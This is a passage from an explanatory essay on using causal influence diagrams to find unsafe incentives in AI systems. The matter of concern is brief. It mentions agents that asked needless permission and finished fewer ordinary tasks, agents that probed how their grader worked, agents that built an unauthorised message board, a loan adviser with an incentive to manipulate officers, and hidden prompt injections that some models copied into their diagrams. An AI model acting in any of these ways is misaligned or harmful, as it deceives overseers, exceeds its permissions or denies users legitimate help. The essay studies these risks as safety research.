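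The comparison is also hard to apply to proposals without a single central agent. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI may consist of many separate services, some of which make predictions while others plan or train further services. Each service can have its own decision node, but the collection isn't naturally described as an agent with a goal.

In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the diagrams can reveal risks before training and inspire better designs. Their examples are a mouse in a maze and small models of learning systems, and they don't name a product or model that Google DeepMind checked this way before release. The published uses of the method, from the recommender to MONA, are mostly research examples.

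### Letting a language model draw the diagram

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses causal influence diagrams while a system is running. Before acting, a language model draws a diagram of its own task by calling functions built on PyCID that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The program then converts the diagram to text and puts it in the prompt, with instructions to work out which node the current step belongs to and what each action would lead to. The model may revise the diagram after every step.

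In this method, unlike the screening procedure, the utility nodes represent what the model ought to care about, such as finishing the task and protecting privacy, rather than the objective it was trained on. The diagram serves as a structured way to think about consequences, and the four tests aren't used.

In one task, a user asked a phone assistant to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. GPT-4o, given an ordinary safety prompt, explained that the message was sensitive and then shared it anyway. It asked for consent first when given a diagram that included a node for privacy violation.

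The researchers tested four models from 2024 on three benchmarks. RedCode-Exec, the largest, has 4,050 cases in which a coding agent should refuse to write or run harmful code. The models refused this often:

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal Influence Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
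| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The improvement is substantial, but the harmful code still achieved its purpose in 34 to 52 per cent of cases. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 openly harmful requests, the gain over an ordinary safety prompt was smaller because the models already refused most of them. The models also did worse on some of the benchmark's harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web.

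Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. On MobileSafetyBench, which tests agents that operate a phone, GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of high-risk tasks when it could revise its diagram and 37.1 per cent when it had to keep the original. In one task, the user tells the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, but the friend's plan to commit a theft appears only in the text messages, so a diagram drawn from the instruction alone could not include it. A designer who analyses a system before deployment has the same problem with anything the system encounters only after deployment.

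The extra work roughly tripled the cost of each action, although on RedCode-Exec a cheaper model could draw the diagrams without worsening the results. GPT-4o and Claude also completed up to 14 per cent fewer ordinary phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading messages.

An attacker can also corrupt the diagram. MobileSafetyBench includes ten tasks in which a message or post contains hidden instructions to the agent. The diagrams helped GPT-4o resist seven of these attacks, up from one, and Claude resist all ten, up from seven. Gemini resisted only one and Qwen three, and both sometimes added nodes from the attacker's text to their diagrams.

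These experiments support asking a model to think about consequences, but they are weaker evidence that the diagram's arrows help. The method also makes the model write down possible harms and return to them at each step, and a plain list used the same way might help just as much. Hahm and colleagues compared the method with other safety prompts and with diagrams that stayed fixed, but neither comparison separates the effect of the arrows from the effect of listing and revisiting harms.

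### Finding the agent

The procedure's first step assumes that the designer knows which variable is the decision and whose decision it is. *Discovering Agents*, the work behind the DeepMind post, offers an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

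The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It goes left or right, may slip on the icy floor, and gets cheese if it ends up on the right square. The ordinary diagram has arrows from the mouse's choice to its new position and from there to whether it gets cheese. The test for an agent adds a second node for each variable, called a mechanism, to represent the rule that produces it. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the usual location of the cheese.

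To test whether one mechanism responds to another, the experimenter changes the second and keeps the rest fixed. The mouse changes its policy if the ice gets more slippery or the cheese moves, so arrows run from both of those mechanisms to the policy. To separate goals from means, the experimenter can remove the effect of the mouse's position on the cheese. The mouse's policy would then stop responding to how slippery the ice is. But it would still respond to changes in the cheese's location, even though getting cheese has no further effects in the model. These responses identify the cheese as the utility and the mouse's choice as the decision.

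*Discovering Agents* turns these experiments into algorithms, with theorems that give the conditions under which they recover the right diagram. To test the loan adviser, the bank would change how it computes ratings, retrain the adviser and see whether the advice changes. Retraining is essential because an adviser with fixed parameters would give the same advice whatever the rating rule was. The system that adapts is therefore the training process and the adviser together.

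#### A mistake the test can catch

The work also answers a doubt about incentive analysis that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses the action. The actor just follows the critic's advice, so it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent. The critic's objective is accuracy, with utility

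−(reward − estimate)².

In that diagram, the state of the world isn't on any path of arrows from the critic's estimates to the critic's utility. The test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, even though the system as a whole works to bring about states with high reward.

In the experiments, changing how actions affect the world changes the critic's estimates, and the actor changes only because the critic does. But the actor responds directly to changes in how its own score depends on those estimates, so it is a second agent with its own utility. The tests for a single agent don't apply to the corrected diagram, and *Discovering Agents* says researchers still need a concept for influence that two agents exert together. Until they develop one, a designer can draw the actor and critic as one agent that maximises reward, which puts the state back on the path.

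#### How far this settles the question

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on incentives, objected that someone has to sort the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms before the test can be used. It isn't obvious whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or how accurate an ant's picture of a coming battle must be before we can say the ant fights to save its queen. Carey thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to make identifying them practical.

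Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that the division follows naturally from the ordinary variables when the same situation repeats many times. He said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designer. He hoped to study "proper agents", which adapt without another round of evolution or training. Language-model agents that work out how a grader operates during a task, as the ones in the Hugging Face incident tried to, seem closer to proper agents than the loan adviser does.

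The results also depend on which variables the modeller starts with. Zachary Kenton, the lead author, expected that merging variables would still show whether a system contains an agent, but could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. He estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. For a large language model this would take a lot of compute, since each change of mechanism could require another training run. Everitt considered the practical algorithms almost irrelevant and saw the main value in clearer concepts. On that view, a designer can usefully ask of any proposed decision node whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

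### What the method assumes

#### A known and stable graph

The tests are reliable only if the arrows in the diagram are correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that many arrows follow from the design itself. The bank knows what the adviser sees and how the software computes a rating because it built both. But it can't tell from the design whether the area someone lives in affects their ability to repay, or whether officers judge without prejudice.

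When the structure is uncertain, the 2019 paper suggests repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams, which is feasible because the tests are simple. As a shortcut, a cautious designer can include every plausible arrow between chance variables in one diagram. This can create false alarms, but it can't hide an incentive, because an arrow's effect may be zero. An incorrect arrow into the decision, however, can hide an incentive. If the bank drew a nonexistent link from postcode to advice, ethnicity would wrongly appear to have no value of information. The designer should therefore include only the observations that the system certainly has.

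A structure that changes while the system runs is also hard to diagram. If an adviser can choose whether to order a credit report, the designer can add a node for the report that is blank unless the adviser orders it. But an agent that writes its own software can create channels that nobody thought to list, as the agents with the unauthorised message board did. Everitt and colleagues note that decision trees represent such changes better, since each branch can have its own structure, though a tree quickly becomes too large to read.

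#### An optimal agent

Analysts usually justify assuming an optimal policy by arguing that better systems come closer to one. This argument is stronger for a system that is improving steadily than for one whose behaviour has settled into a crude pattern.

Newer models are meant to include the limits of real agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the structural causal influence model so that earlier events can constrain a decision, as when a consumer can't spend more than their savings and income. The extended model can also repeat over time, with a variable for how much the agent values the future. It can represent how an agent forms its memories, so the agent can forget and need not update its beliefs perfectly.

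Modellers can combine these models or split them into parts. In a two-period example, a consumer's savings are the only link between the periods, so a program can solve the second period first and use the answer to solve the first. This could suit an AI system made of several components, but Benthall and Lujan focus mainly on economic and policy simulation and leave models with several agents to future work. Someone screening a design would use such a model to calculate what a limited agent would do, which requires far more detail than drawing arrows.

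#### Presence without strength

A graphical test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. In the loan example, it gives the same "yes" for the officer's belief whether officers accept 60 per cent of refusals unread or 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the adviser would recommend lending to the northern applicant with a low income even if the officer read the advice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which comes with using an analysis that works before anyone has numbers. Once the designer has rough numbers, a calculation like the one above can show which of the flagged incentives would change the system's behaviour.

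An experiment on the finished system can also help. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) calls analysis from causal graphs "descriptive" and proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when someone changes an incentive. If the change never enters the agent's decision problem, the measured response should be zero, even if someone describes the incentive persuasively.

In 240 runs with two language models, wording a prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This doesn't show that the models were responding to an incentive, because they also had more resources to solve the task with. Su's proposal to measure responses is more useful to a designer than this experiment.

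#### Causal reasoning

The diagrams assume that an agent chooses actions for their effects. Some agents might instead treat their own choice as evidence about things that choice can't affect. Suppose two branches of the bank run identical copies of the adviser. A diagram with a separate decision for each copy would have no arrow from one copy's advice to the other's, so it would show no control channel between them. But a copy could reason that the other will recommend whatever it recommends, and choose as if it controlled both.

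Everitt and colleagues accept that agents of this kind would need a different theory of incentives. Hahm and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must learn a causal model for its policy to stay robust when conditions change, which gives some reason to expect advanced systems to understand causes. But an agent can know that its choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice and still take the connection between the two choices into account.

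#### The right objective and the right beliefs

The most serious assumption for trained systems is that they pursue the objective in the diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because the system may never receive another reward once training ends and its parameters are fixed. The paper argues that the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so this utility predicts its behaviour, which is all Dennett's intentional stance requires.

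The assumption therefore needs testing. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin acted as if its objective were to reach the end of the level, so a diagram with the coin as utility would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the new levels. The loan adviser could likewise learn to copy the officers it trained with, and keep doing so after the bank replaces their ratings with repayment records. The bank can't list every objective that would have earned similar ratings in training, but it can draw another diagram for each likely one and protect the variables identified in any of these diagrams.

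A system's beliefs raise a similar problem, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Everitt and colleagues point to networks of influence diagrams, which Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer developed in 2008 to represent what agents believe about their situation and about one another. A designer could use such a network to show both the actual evaluation and the evaluation the system is likely to imagine. For the loan adviser, the diagram of the imagined evaluation might still have an arrow from advice to the officer's belief after the bank has removed that link. An adviser that wrongly believed officers were still reading its advice would keep trying to persuade them.
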